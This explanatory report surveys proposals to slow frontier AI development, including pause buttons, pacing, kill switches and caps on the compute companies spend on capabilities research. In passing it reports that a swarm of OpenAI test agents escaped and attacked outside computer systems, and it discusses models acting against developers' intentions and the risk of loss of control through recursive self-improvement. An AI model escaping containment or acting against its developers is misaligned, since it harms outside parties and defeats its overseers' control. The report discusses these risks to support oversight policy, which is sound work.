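# Pause buttons and other proposals to slow AI development without a full pause

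## From the 2023 call for a pause to proposals for slowing AI down

Proposals to slow AI development fall between letting companies build more capable AI as fast as they can and halting that work altogether. Some would give governments or companies a tested means of stopping in an emergency. Others would slow the work now, for example by capping the computing power a company may use to improve its models, or by making it wait before it uses a new model in its own research. The call for an outright pause came first, in 2023. Most detailed designs for these more limited measures date from 2026, when AI systems were already doing much of the work of building their successors.

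### How companies build and run frontier models

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. It begins as a very large set of numbers with no useful content. During training, a company's computers run the model on huge amounts of text and other data, compare its predictions with what comes next, and adjust the numbers to make its predictions slightly better. Further training rewards the model for completing tasks, such as fixing a bug in a program. The company then runs the finished model to answer requests, which is called inference. An agent is a model that works through a long task on its own, using software tools.

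Training and inference both use compute, the computing power of specialised chips in data centres. Engineers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Training one big model uses only part of a company's compute, because its researchers also run many experiments. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of how a company might divide its compute. In it, 64% goes to capabilities research, meaning the experiments, training runs and AI agents that make models more capable. Serving customers takes 19%, other research 4%, and programs that screen for misuse another 4%, while 7% sits idle. With a split like that, a company could do far less research without taking any compute away from its customers.

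AI models now do a growing share of AI research. In *When AI builds itself*, an Anthropic essay of 4 June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reported that the company's model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Favaro and Clark warned that counting lines almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Anthropic also gives each new model the same task of making the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. Claude's average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. People still chose which problems to work on and which results to trust.

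If models learned to do that part too, they could design and build their own more capable successors with little human input, a process called recursive self-improvement. Compute would then set the pace of progress, and the people who test models for dangerous behaviour could fall behind. Today's models occasionally act against their developers' intentions, and Favaro and Clark also worried that such faults might compound as each model builds the next, until people lose control. They did not call this outcome inevitable. Human review of code had already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, and slow steps like that limit the whole process however fast the rest runs.

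### Full pause, pause button, pacing and kill switch

People often confuse four ideas in public debate. One is a full pause, which is a general halt to the development of more capable AI, either for a fixed time or until stated conditions are met. The standard example is the six-month pause that campaigners requested in 2023.

A pause button is the technical, legal and institutional ability to stop or slow development on demand, built before anyone needs it. Someone can favour building one while opposing its use. For example, Anthropic promised in its June essay to help build systems that AI developers could use to verify that their rivals around the world had stopped or slowed development.

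Pacing means deliberately delaying the arrival of AI of a given capability, without necessarily stopping development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines it in nearly those terms, and adds that the delay applies within a given jurisdiction, which may be one country or many. For example, Larsen and Dean propose limiting capabilities research to 15% of a company's compute from January 2027. They roughly estimate that this would delay an "intelligence explosion", a runaway burst of AI progress, by a year. Companies would keep training models and selling access to them.

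A kill switch shuts down or restricts a particular AI system that is already running. Something similar happened in 2026, when Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models went out of service for several weeks to comply with export controls, as Fortune (2026) reported in July. Such a measure can remove a dangerous model from use within hours, but it does not by itself prevent anyone from training the next one, so it does little to address concerns about the speed of AI development.

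### Input limits, safety gates and speed limits

Pacing is the least clearly defined of the four terms. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, the policy writer Anton Leicht (2026) complained that no one knows what it means concretely, so opponents attack things its supporters do not want and supporters claim benefits it would never bring. Leicht proposes sorting the designs by what they restrict.

Input limits, such as the 15% cap, reduce the resources that go into improving AI, especially compute. Leicht thinks these limits are popular because they are easy to measure and agree on, but he also thinks they are fairly easy to game.

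Safety gates are standards that a developer must meet before continuing development. The harder the standard is to meet, the longer the delay, and a company that cannot satisfy the assessors may wait indefinitely.

Speed limits cap how much AI can progress in a given period. In November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed one: a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may help improve the next. Parekh (2026) reported in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Anthropic had meanwhile adopted its own 14-day wait.

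Each type requires different knowledge. Enforcing an input limit requires knowing how many chips there are and what they are doing. A safety gate requires a trusted safety test, and a speed limit requires an agreed way to measure how far one model has advanced on another, or at least a clock that starts at a definite moment. Leicht would combine all three in sequence but concedes that practical constraints make most of them "almost unworkable today". Leicht still sees reason to work on them, expecting that fast progress or a run of accidents will frighten politicians into acting and that, if no careful design is ready by then, they will use a crude one, such as closing a laboratory or two or banning the release of new models.

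Leicht also separates pacing from safety legislation. Someone might want strict safety rules without caring about the overall speed of progress, or dislike such rules but still want frontier development to slow so that, for instance, defenders against cyberattacks have time to adapt without much regulation. The distinction is useful, but it is less clear for the safety gate, where the safety rule itself causes the delay.

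### The 2023 letter and the 2025 statement

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter called on all AI laboratories to pause immediately, for at least six months, the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. It said the pause should be public and verifiable, but no major lab paused.

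The letter also touched on a milder idea. It quoted an OpenAI statement suggesting that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to "limit the rate of growth of compute" for new models, and replied that this point had come. Such an agreement would have been an input limit in Leicht's sense, but the six-month halt drew the attention.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) supports slowing down now but criticizes the 2023 proposal because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. It argues that the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect, so studying them for the risks of later systems would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This objection applies to research into the models and has less force against a pause meant to let laws and institutions catch up. The essay itself counts time for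 public deliberation among the benefits of slowing down.

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a much shorter text, the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a prohibition on developing AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental work. The statement had over 50,000 signatories when the AI Safety Newsletter printed it, and the institute soon counted almost 65,000. The signatories included eight Nobel laureates, the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and political figures as far apart as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice.

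The statement was narrower than the 2023 letter because it left ordinary AI development alone, but it was also far stricter. The letter specified how long its pause should last, whereas the statement's prohibition was to last until there was broad scientific consensus that the work could proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support for it. The statement named nobody to judge when either condition was met.

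### "When AI builds itself" and the option to pause

Anthropic's June 2026 essay brought the discussion into the industry. Favaro and Clark argued that the world would benefit from "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", so that society's institutions and alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) could keep up.

Favaro and Clark asked for a pause button but did not ask anyone to press it. Many readers misunderstood this. Fortune (2026) wrongly reported the next day that Anthropic was "urging an industrywide pause in AI development". Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) made the same mistake, describing the company as calling on the world's major laboratories to decelerate or temporarily pause. Quartz (2026) correctly described the request as one for a coordinated mechanism, and Scientific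 American reported that companies "should be ready to slow down".

The error is understandable, because the essay opens its policy section by saying that an effective slowdown would probably be a good thing, and Anthropic said it expected to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. But most of the rest explains why this could not happen yet. Several well-funded laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need proof that the others had stopped. Training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and a laboratory that continued in secret could take the lead. The parties would also have to agree in advance on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. One company could stop alone immediately, but Favaro and Clark think this would only change who was in front.

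Some critics understood the request and still disliked it. Outlook Business quoted David Sacks, a former adviser to President Trump on AI, who accused Anthropic of warning about the end of humanity while racing ahead: "you want the government to save us from... you". The AI researcher Gary Marcus thought the company was preparing for its stock market flotation and wanted people to discuss "an option they don't actually plan to take". Marcus was questioning Anthropic's sincerity, which the text of an essay cannot settle. What Anthropic did to build the mechanism is better evidence.

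### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter and Amodei's essay

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to create "technical and governance tools" to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The statement had 1,134 signatories at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*), and Willison later recorded 1,324. The signatories include Amodei; Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, who lead research at OpenAI; Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist; and Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer.

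The signatories did not ask any company to slow down. They proposed no date, compute cap or capability threshold, and they did not specify what the tools would be. Fortune called the wording "notably careful and slightly vague", and the vagueness probably helped attract so many signatories. In a personal comment beneath the statement, Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" that the world must coordinate to slow. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed to establish common knowledge that coordination might become necessary, and hoped that laboratories would start designing mechanisms before the government got involved.

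They said they turned to Washington because competition puts every company and country under pressure not to slow down first. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that industry leaders held the same view and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had spoken of discussing the "need" to slow AI.

Amodei went further on 12 September. The essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* says outright that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, and gives two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. And in July a swarm of OpenAI's test agents had escaped and attacked outside computer systems, which persuaded Amodei that a more capable swarm with the same faults could do catastrophic damage. The plan has three steps:

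- Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access, a continuing view of its systems and safety practices. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

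For Amodei, pacing means that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outsiders confirm it. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Under Leicht's classification, his proposal is mostly a safety gate, with a speed limit in the second step.

Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, both responded favourably. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, describes this as a rare moment of agreement among the big laboratories, with other forces still pushing the opposite way. Karpf accepted Amodei's point that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but objected to hearing it from Anthropic, which was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He also doubted that the industry should police itself.

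Others thought Amodei had asked for too little. In the November sequel, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Responding for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) argued in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the best course was to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown. Much of their disagreement is about how long the safety work will take. Amodei believes that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the danger. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the United States' lead over China.

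## Whether to build a pause button before anyone decides to pause

Governments can start building a pause button without first settling the disagreement between Amodei and Lifland. The case for starting early rests on option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until they know more, even if they never pause. A town gets the same benefit from training firefighters, even in a year without fires.

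### The argument from option value

Nobody knows whether governments will ever need to slow AI development, and the evidence will improve, which is a reason to wait before building the ability to do so. The argument for starting now is that this ability takes a long time to build and governments may get little warning before they need it.

Winter and Bullock (2026) think in *Radical Optionality* that building a pause button would take years. Governments have to recruit scarce experts, set up secure ways to test models and share the results, and design powers that are both flexible and lawful. Institutions also tend to react late to exponential growth. The International Energy Agency, for example, underestimated the growth of solar power for more than a decade. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) think in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* that if AI takes over AI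 research, progress could speed up quickly and with little warning.

Suppose, for illustration, that a government needs 12 months to develop the ability to stop dangerous training, and clear evidence of danger appears 3 months before the harm begins. If the government starts preparing when it sees the evidence, it will be ready 9 months too late. To be ready in time, it must start at least 9 months before the evidence appears, when nobody can yet show that it will need the button.

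People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still accept this argument. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 5% and someone who puts it at 50% may both want to be able to stop. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July asked for tools to slow AI "if it ever becomes necessary", in the words of Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Leicht thinks a full pause would be a blunder, because AI progress would later resume in a worse position, but still wants mechanisms for slowing down to be ready. They agree on fairly little, though, because people have meant quite different things by "the ability to stop".

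### Larsen's brakes, MIRI's Off Switch and "Radical Optionality"

Thomas Larsen, who later co-wrote the proposal for a 15% cap on capabilities research, made an early version of the case in 2023 while at the Center for AI Policy, a group that was drafting US legislation. He was not calling for a pause at the time. A six-month pause would probably just delay the training runs companies had already scheduled, while they stockpiled chips and improved their methods, and AI would jump ahead when the pause ended.

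Larsen wanted the US government to be able to monitor AI development and to slow or stop it. For monitoring, Larsen proposed a regulator that followed the technology and knew who owned the largest computing clusters, and legal protection for whistleblowers. The most advanced projects would need licences, with a fast track for plainly harmless ones such as weather models. In an emergency, the regulator could order a single company to stop or, if the danger was great enough, begin a moratorium on all potentially dangerous development, which the president and eventually Congress could confirm. Larsen put the chance of AI capable of causing a catastrophe by 2030 at more than 20%, and thought this made the work urgent.

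In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue for a global pause button, which they call the "Off Switch". They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superhuman AI to cause human extinction by default. The Off Switch would let a legitimate authority, such as the US government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of countries, halt all dangerous AI development and use, for decades if necessary. It would include a kill switch for particular systems, and it could have several levels, with shorter or longer halts covering different activities. A minimal version might work only within the United States.

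Barnett and Scher want the switch to be used eventually. They recognise that the political will is missing, so they mainly ask that humanity "preserve the option to halt". They argue that sceptics should support this too, since the same monitoring would help against terrorism and the spread of dangerous capabilities. But they do not offer a detailed design, which they list among the most important open research questions, along with who should control the switch and how many false alarms to accept.

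Winter and Bullock are much less alarmed. They expect new technologies to do more good than harm in the long run, and they oppose a treaty banning frontier development. Their argument starts from four assumptions:

- AI may bring about a change as large as the industrial revolution within ten years.
- Nobody can say with any confidence what such AI will be able to do, or how best to govern it.
- Governments will inevitably oversee a technology with such military importance.
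- The institutions to do this well take years to build.

They conclude that governments should avoid strict rules for now and spend almost without limit on building the ability to regulate well later. Building that ability means requiring companies to report on their models, protecting whistleblowers, testing models, helping companies guard against theft and, above all, hiring experts.

They also want regulators to be able to update their own definitions. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. California would have needed another law to change the threshold.

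Unlike Larsen and MIRI, Winter and Bullock deliberately leave out a new emergency power to stop development. Their plan would help a government prepare to build a pause button by making sure it was well informed and well staffed when a crisis came, but the government would still have to find the legal authority to act.

### When building pays

Building the ability early is worthwhile if

C + M < p × H

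where C is the cost of preparing, M is the expected cost of misuse, p is the chance that governments will need the button, and H is the harm that having it ready would avert.

In another invented example, preparation costs $1 billion and there is a 5% chance that a government will wrongly stop development at a cost of $100 billion, so M is $5 billion and the left side is $6 billion. If there is a 10% chance of needing the button and it would avert $200 billion of harm, the right side is $20 billion and building it is worthwhile. If the chance is only 2%, the right side falls to $4 billion and building it is not worthwhile. Halving the risk of misuse would make it worthwhile again by reducing the left side to $3.5 billion, whereas halving the preparation budget would reduce the left side only to $5.5 billion.

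Winter and Bullock think the financial cost hardly matters. They argue that even a 5% chance of improving the arrival of such an important technology would justify the money spent on a measure many times over. This argument is more convincing for their own plan than for MIRI's, because their plan leaves out emergency powers and, with them, most of M.

H is easy to overstate. It includes only the harm that a prepared government would avert and an unprepared one would not, and Lifland and colleagues believe the US government could already make American companies slow down with almost no preparation. For instance, it could order them to use all their compute to serve customers, which would leave none for training. Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, think even a deal with China needs only auditors with comprehensive access to the major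 AI companies, not futuristic technology. If they are right, the 12 months in the example is too long for a simple stop.

Lifland and colleagues still favour preparation, because it would reduce the downsides of a slowdown and make it more effective. Fist and colleagues explain that a government that wanted a reliable international agreement today would probably have to use mass inspections or shut down data centres, so "pacing" might become "a euphemism for pausing". The export-control order against Anthropic in June 2026 suggests the kind of measure an unprepared government would use at home. Preparation therefore mainly lets a government stop the dangerous work and leave the rest alone.

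### What preparation consists of

Fist and colleagues wrote their report for the Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours faster innovation, and published it nine days after *Pacing the Frontier*. They do not think that the automation of AI research justifies a slowdown yet. If it ever does, they propose that the government identify which research activities are dangerous and set a threshold for each. Once a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move staff and compute to work on serving customers, making AI safer or protecting society.

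They make 23 recommendations for getting ready. Each must take few resources, or be useful for some other reason, in case the danger never appears. It must also avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, putting cautious companies at a disadvantage, or creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

Much of the list is about disclosure. The report recommends that companies publish how they divide their compute, which research tasks they give to AI and how often people check the results. It also recommends that Congress require reports of serious incidents, including those involving models a company uses only internally. California and New York already have transparency laws for frontier AI, but neither would have required OpenAI to disclose the July escape of its test agents.

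The government also needs people who can understand this information. Fist and colleagues want Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, at least $84 million a year. The institute had earlier proposed that CAISI have a staff of 184. CAISI would place some of its staff inside the AI companies and have a direct line to a senior official in the White House or cabinet.

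CAISI would then write the emergency plan, covering risk thresholds, the human oversight that automated research requires, and ways to move researchers and compute without ruining the companies. Fist and colleagues do not expect anyone to follow the plan exactly. They think its main value is that government and industry would have thought through the "day after" a sudden jump in capabilities. They also recommend tighter controls on chip exports, talks with China on joint guidelines, and a consortium to develop technology for verifying agreements, a field in which barely 50 people work worldwide.

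None of the 23 would give anyone a new power to order a stop. Like Winter and Bullock, the institute keeps the risk of misuse low by preparing only what would support such a power.

The AI Futures Project would go further and test some of the mechanisms. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, suggests starting with regular, externally audited reports from each company on how much compute goes to capabilities research, safety research and customers. The reports would not restrict anything at first, but Lifland argues that almost any later restriction would depend on them, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

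Lifland and colleagues also describe something close to a pilot for a restriction. The government would require companies to spend perhaps 5% of their compute on safety research and publish the results. At that level, it would not matter much if companies used all of that compute to make models more capable. Officials and auditors would adjust the rules until the work produced safety research without advancing capabilities too much, and then raise the requirement to about 25%. A trial like this could expose loopholes that a written plan cannot, while they would still do little harm.

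### Objections to building it early

Winter and Bullock take seriously the worry that a regulator with new powers will look for reasons to use them. They reply that most of what they propose, such as reporting rules and better hiring, is hard to abuse, and that elected politicians should supervise the rest. They concede much more about emergency powers. In the spring of 2026, the US Department of War was in a contract dispute with Anthropic. Winter and Bullock think the government was abusing powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish the company for lawful negotiating positions. But they note that a government might need to do the same things in a real emergency, such as forcing a company to change a model.

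Good design can reduce the danger. Lifland and colleagues point out that a limit on compute would apply equally to every frontier company, so a government could not easily use it against one it disliked. Case-by-case judgements of risk would make that easier. Barnett and Scher would have many countries enforce the Off Switch together, under the same rules for all. These are reasonable safeguards, but no one has tried them on AI. Political interference can also happen without a pause button, as the dispute with Anthropic involved powers the government already had. M should therefore count only the misuse that the new ability adds.

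Another worry is that politicians who have funded a pause button may feel that they have dealt with the problem, and put off restrictions they should impose now. This matters most to people who think the danger is close. In Lifland's view, an immediate pause would also show China that the United States is serious, and a long programme of preparation could become an excuse for delaying one. Barnett and Scher warn that "humanity loses" if the Off Switch is pressed too late.

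The usual reply is that the same work helps either way. Winter and Bullock urge supporters of stricter rules to back the measures the two propose and keep campaigning for more, since a ban has no realistic chance of becoming law soon. Lifland wants audited compute reports as a first step towards a slowdown. Larsen and Dean would combine preparation with restraint, with governments using the time gained by a compute cap to build something more durable. This answers the objection only if the preparation leads to action. A government could decide in advance what evidence would make it act, to reduce the risk that building the button becomes a way of postponing the decision.

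The Internet Governance Project, a research group that studies internet policy, doubts the danger itself. Responding to Anthropic's June essay, it rejected the idea that recursive self-improvement would produce an autonomous, all-powerful AI. It noted that three years after the 2023 letter, humanity was still here and US unemployment was only 4.3%. Neither fact is much evidence about whether AI can speed up AI research. Better evidence was mixed in the summer of 2026. Fist and colleagues reported in August that Anthropic's own tests showed capabilities growing faster with its latest models, while tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speedup. Amodei reported a sharp acceleration a month later.

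This uncertainty lowers p, but not to zero, and the case for building the button needs only a modest chance. The button could also be useful without runaway improvement, since OpenAI's agents escaped in July without any such improvement.

The project's other argument is harder to answer. The project once tried to help create a neutral international body to identify who was behind cyberattacks, and learned that the obstacle was rival countries' refusal to commit themselves, not a lack of knowledge about what to build. It expects the same with AI, and adds that a global pause that did work would require systematic surveillance of computing around the world. This is a serious problem for MIRI's global Off Switch, since years of preparation would avert nothing if the main powers refused to take part, but it is much less of a problem for a domestic button.

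Others would rather work on resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm done with AI. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call it the most neglected defence and want it to become central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and a pause button would do nothing about models that people already have. They criticise those who see slowing AI as the main way to keep society safe, though they accept that slowing change can provide valuable time.

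Fist and colleagues agree with much of this and include resilience in their preparations. They propose using AI to find and fix flaws in widely used software, and spending $80 million a year on an early-warning system for new pathogens. Such defences would let society tolerate more capable AI before anyone had to slow its development. They argue that the US government would not have needed to restrict Anthropic's Mythos model if software companies and infrastructure operators could fix security flaws quickly enough.

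Resilience is a weaker substitute for a slowdown where attack is easier than defence. Fist and colleagues think attack is easier in biology, because attackers mostly lack knowledge, which AI can supply, while defenders need factories and equipment that take longer to build. Barnett and Scher doubt that defences will keep up at all. In such cases a slowdown could give defenders the time they need, so the two approaches support each other. But they compete for people who understand both AI and government, who are scarcer than money. That favours starting with work that serves both approaches, such as giving CAISI enough staff to test what new models can do.

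## Limiting the computing power companies spend on improving AI

Most proposals to slow AI development start by restricting compute, because outsiders can count it more easily than anything else that goes into AI research. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that a chip has a known speed and memory, and that only a few companies own enough chips to build frontier models. Nobody can count ideas in the same way, and researchers take them along when they change jobs.

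Compute also strongly affects how fast research goes. Researchers, and increasingly AI agents, think of ways to improve a model and write the code to try them, but they need compute to find out which ones work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that AI caused 80% of the speedup in Anthropic's research over the past year. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that compute accounts for more of the speedup than this estimate implies, since a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute for their experiments. Allowing for that extra compute brings AI's share below half, which makes a limit on research compute look more effective.

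### Capping a share of a company's compute

The most detailed proposals limit the share of a company's compute that can go to capabilities research. The company keeps all its chips and can buy more. Suppose it has 100,000 chips and uses 64,000 for capabilities research, the same share as in Larsen and Dean's example. Under a 15% cap, it could use only 15,000 for that research and would have to move the other 49,000 to something else, such as serving customers or research that only makes AI safer.

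This costs the company less than switching the chips off, since it can sell what they produce. The idea also appeals to some people who want AI to spread quickly. Leicht reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested moving more of Meta's compute from research to inference. David Sacks, who attacked Anthropic's June essay, has similarly argued for spending more compute on good products and less on a process that might become uncontrollable.

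A cap on all capabilities research is broader than the pause in the 2023 letter, which applied only to training more powerful models. Lifland thinks a slowdown works much better if it also covers research. Lifland's reason, which Larsen also gave in 2023, is that companies would otherwise keep improving their methods and jump ahead afterwards. Lifland calls this build-up of unused methods a "software overhang" and adds that China could steal the methods in the meantime.

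### The August design: 70% for customers and 25% for safety

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues proposed minimum shares of compute for the uses they wanted to encourage. For example, each frontier company would spend at least 70% of its compute on serving outside customers and at least 25% on safety research that it published, leaving at most 5% for capabilities research. A company could also meet the safety requirement by donating compute to outside nonprofits.

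Raising the minimum share of compute for customers to 100% would turn the design into a temporary stop to training. Any compute that customers did not use would have to sit idle. Safety experiments would also stop unless the government found a way to exempt them. Lifland and colleagues see this as a stopgap until a rule that lets training resume is ready. Leicht counts it among the crude measures that unprepared politicians might use.

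The 25% requirement depends on what counts as safety research, which is hard to determine. A company knows far more about its own experiments than a regulator does, and most research is only partly about safety. For instance, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and easier to sell.

Lifland and colleagues would require companies to publish the research they do with their safety compute. Auditors would then mainly have to check that the work was published, which is easier than judging what each experiment was for. Suppose a company spends $10 million of its safety compute on an experiment that makes its models more capable. If it could keep the result secret, the advantage over its rivals might be worth far more than $10 million. If it has to publish, every rival gets the improvement for free, so the company has little reason to run the experiment.

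If companies had to publish everything, they would avoid running safety experiments on their newest models, because the code would show competitors how they had built them. Experiments on other models may teach less about the risks. Lifland and colleagues would therefore let companies withhold some kinds of code, such as any that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could ask the auditors to let them withhold more in particular cases. The auditors would see the full records and make sure that companies still published any progress in capabilities. The right balance between publication and secrecy is uncertain, so Lifland and colleagues would start with a pilot at 5% of compute.

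If a company has to publish its research, it can't keep the benefits of misusing its safety compute to itself, but every other developer, including those in China, can use the improvements it publishes. Lifland and colleagues think publishing all AI research makes more sense within an international agreement, so domestically they would require it only for safety research.

Their design also takes the compute for safety research from capabilities research and gives customers more compute than before. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asks whether the compute for safety research should come from customers instead. In Gan's economic model, a regulator tries to reduce the risk of catastrophe but may not take too much service from customers or delay any new capability for too long. If development at full speed had a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, moving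 compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, would cut the chance to 51%. A starting risk of 25% would fall to 14%. Rules that also cut capabilities research lowered the risk by at most one more percentage point.

If Gan is right, a cap on research is not needed to provide resources for safety work. The model is less informative about a cap meant to gain time for laws and institutions, because Gan assumes a maximum delay for any capability. Gan also finds that setting the safety share before knowing how productive safety research will be does little harm, unless that research also makes models more capable. Lifland and colleagues want publication to prevent this side effect.

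### The November design: a 15% cap

In November 2026, Larsen and Dean proposed a more direct limit, which would cap capabilities research itself at 15% of compute. Their example uses a slightly looser cap, under which capabilities research falls from 64% to 19%. The share for customers rises from 19% to 51%, while other research and screening for misuse each rise from 4% to 11%.

Larsen and Dean define capabilities research broadly. Generating or filtering training data counts towards the cap, as does any work that makes models both safer and more capable. They admit that they cannot define the category sharply and that many cases are borderline. They think the exact line matters little, as long as no work outside the cap can make models much more capable.

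This definition deals with the mixed research that was a problem for the August design. But if most safety research also improves capabilities a little, much of it would have to compete with ordinary capabilities research for the same 15%. A company worried about its rivals might well cut the safety work first.

The cap would depend on the audited compute reports that Lifland proposed. SB 27, a California bill introduced in December 2026, contains a similar cap but leaves the percentage blank, according to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

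### How much slower research would go

Cutting research compute by three quarters does not make research four times slower, because researchers would drop their least promising experiments first. A simple way to estimate the effect is

new speed ÷ old speed = (new compute ÷ old compute)^a

where the exponent a describes how strongly the speed of research depends on compute. A company that cuts its research share from 64% to 15% keeps 15/64, or about 23%, of its research compute. If speed grows with the square root of compute, a is 0.5 and speed falls to about 48% of what it was. A year's worth of progress would then take about 25 months. Other exponents give quite different answers:

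| Exponent a | Speed after the cut | Time needed for a year's progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 70% | 17 months |
| 0.45 | 52% | 23 months |
| 0.5 | 48% | 25 months |
| 0.75 | 34% | 36 months |
| 1 | 23% | 51 months |

Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, though nobody knows the right exponents. If labour stayed the same, the cut would slow progress to 52% of its previous speed.

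The amount of labour might change, however, because AI agents that do research also run on compute, which Larsen and Dean count towards the cap. If agents did all the research, and the company cut its agents and its experiments in the same proportion, the two exponents would add up to 1 and speed would fall to 23%. A cap could therefore slow companies more as they automate their research, although better models would offset some of this by getting more work out of each chip.

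The August design is stricter. Lifland and colleagues assume the published safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, so the effective research share is 10%. With the square root, speed would fall to about 40%.

All these figures are for a company whose total compute stays the same. If the total doubled every year, the 15% allowed for research would reach the original 64,000 chips after about 25 months. Research would still be slower than without the cap, since the company would otherwise have used 64% of the larger total. But a cap on the share lets research compute keep growing, and it gives companies another reason to buy chips.

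*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models how growth in computing power affects the length of the tasks that AI can complete. If computing power grows half as fast, so does the length of those tasks. In a model like this, a single cut in the share of computing power spent on research would slow progress sharply at first, but the old rate of growth would gradually return as companies added chips. The forecast leaves out the possibility that better software alone could set off runaway progress, the outcome that supporters of a cap fear most.

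One alternative is to limit the amount of compute a company spends on research instead of the share. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* recommends a hard cap on a company's total research compute and a progressive tax on any use below the cap. The tax would give companies a reason to stay under the cap, and the government could raise the cap over time.

### The estimate of a one-year delay

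Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, which is close to what the square-root example gives. If a year of full-speed work remained, that work would take about 25 months at the lower speed, a delay of 13 months. If only six months of work remained, the same cap would cause a delay of little more than six months. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how near the intelligence explosion is when the cap begins.

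Lifland and colleagues studied the August design using the AI Futures Project's mathematical model of how AI speeds up AI research. They assumed that the limits would begin once AI could do all of a company's software engineering, and that companies would obey them. They based the speed of progress without limits on the median assumptions of two of the project's forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Lifland. Different assumptions about the value of compute, or about how much safety research helps capabilities, would change the result.

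Larsen and Dean say they published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and that they are not very confident in any particular detail. They also think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover. Even so, the cap compares well with the 60-day waiting period that Amodei suggested. That waiting period would delay superintelligence by about four months, according to Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026).

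### Ways around the limits

The people who designed these limits have found many of the loopholes themselves, which gives some support to Leicht's claim that input limits are easy to game.

Before the limit began, a company could use its compute to generate large amounts of training data and save them for later. Lifland and colleagues name this as one of the biggest problems with the 100% rule. The November design counts generating data as capabilities research, so the cap would limit it once in force, but would not affect data the company already had. Starting the cap soon after announcing it would leave less time to stockpile data.

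Customers could also become a source of training data. An outside firm could pay to use a company's model, have it attempt thousands of programming tasks, grade the attempts and sell them back to the company for training. All that compute would be counted as serving a customer. The company could also train on records of its customers' activity. Lifland and colleagues propose that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customer data. Auditors with wide access would check that companies complied, and whistleblowers would have legal protection.

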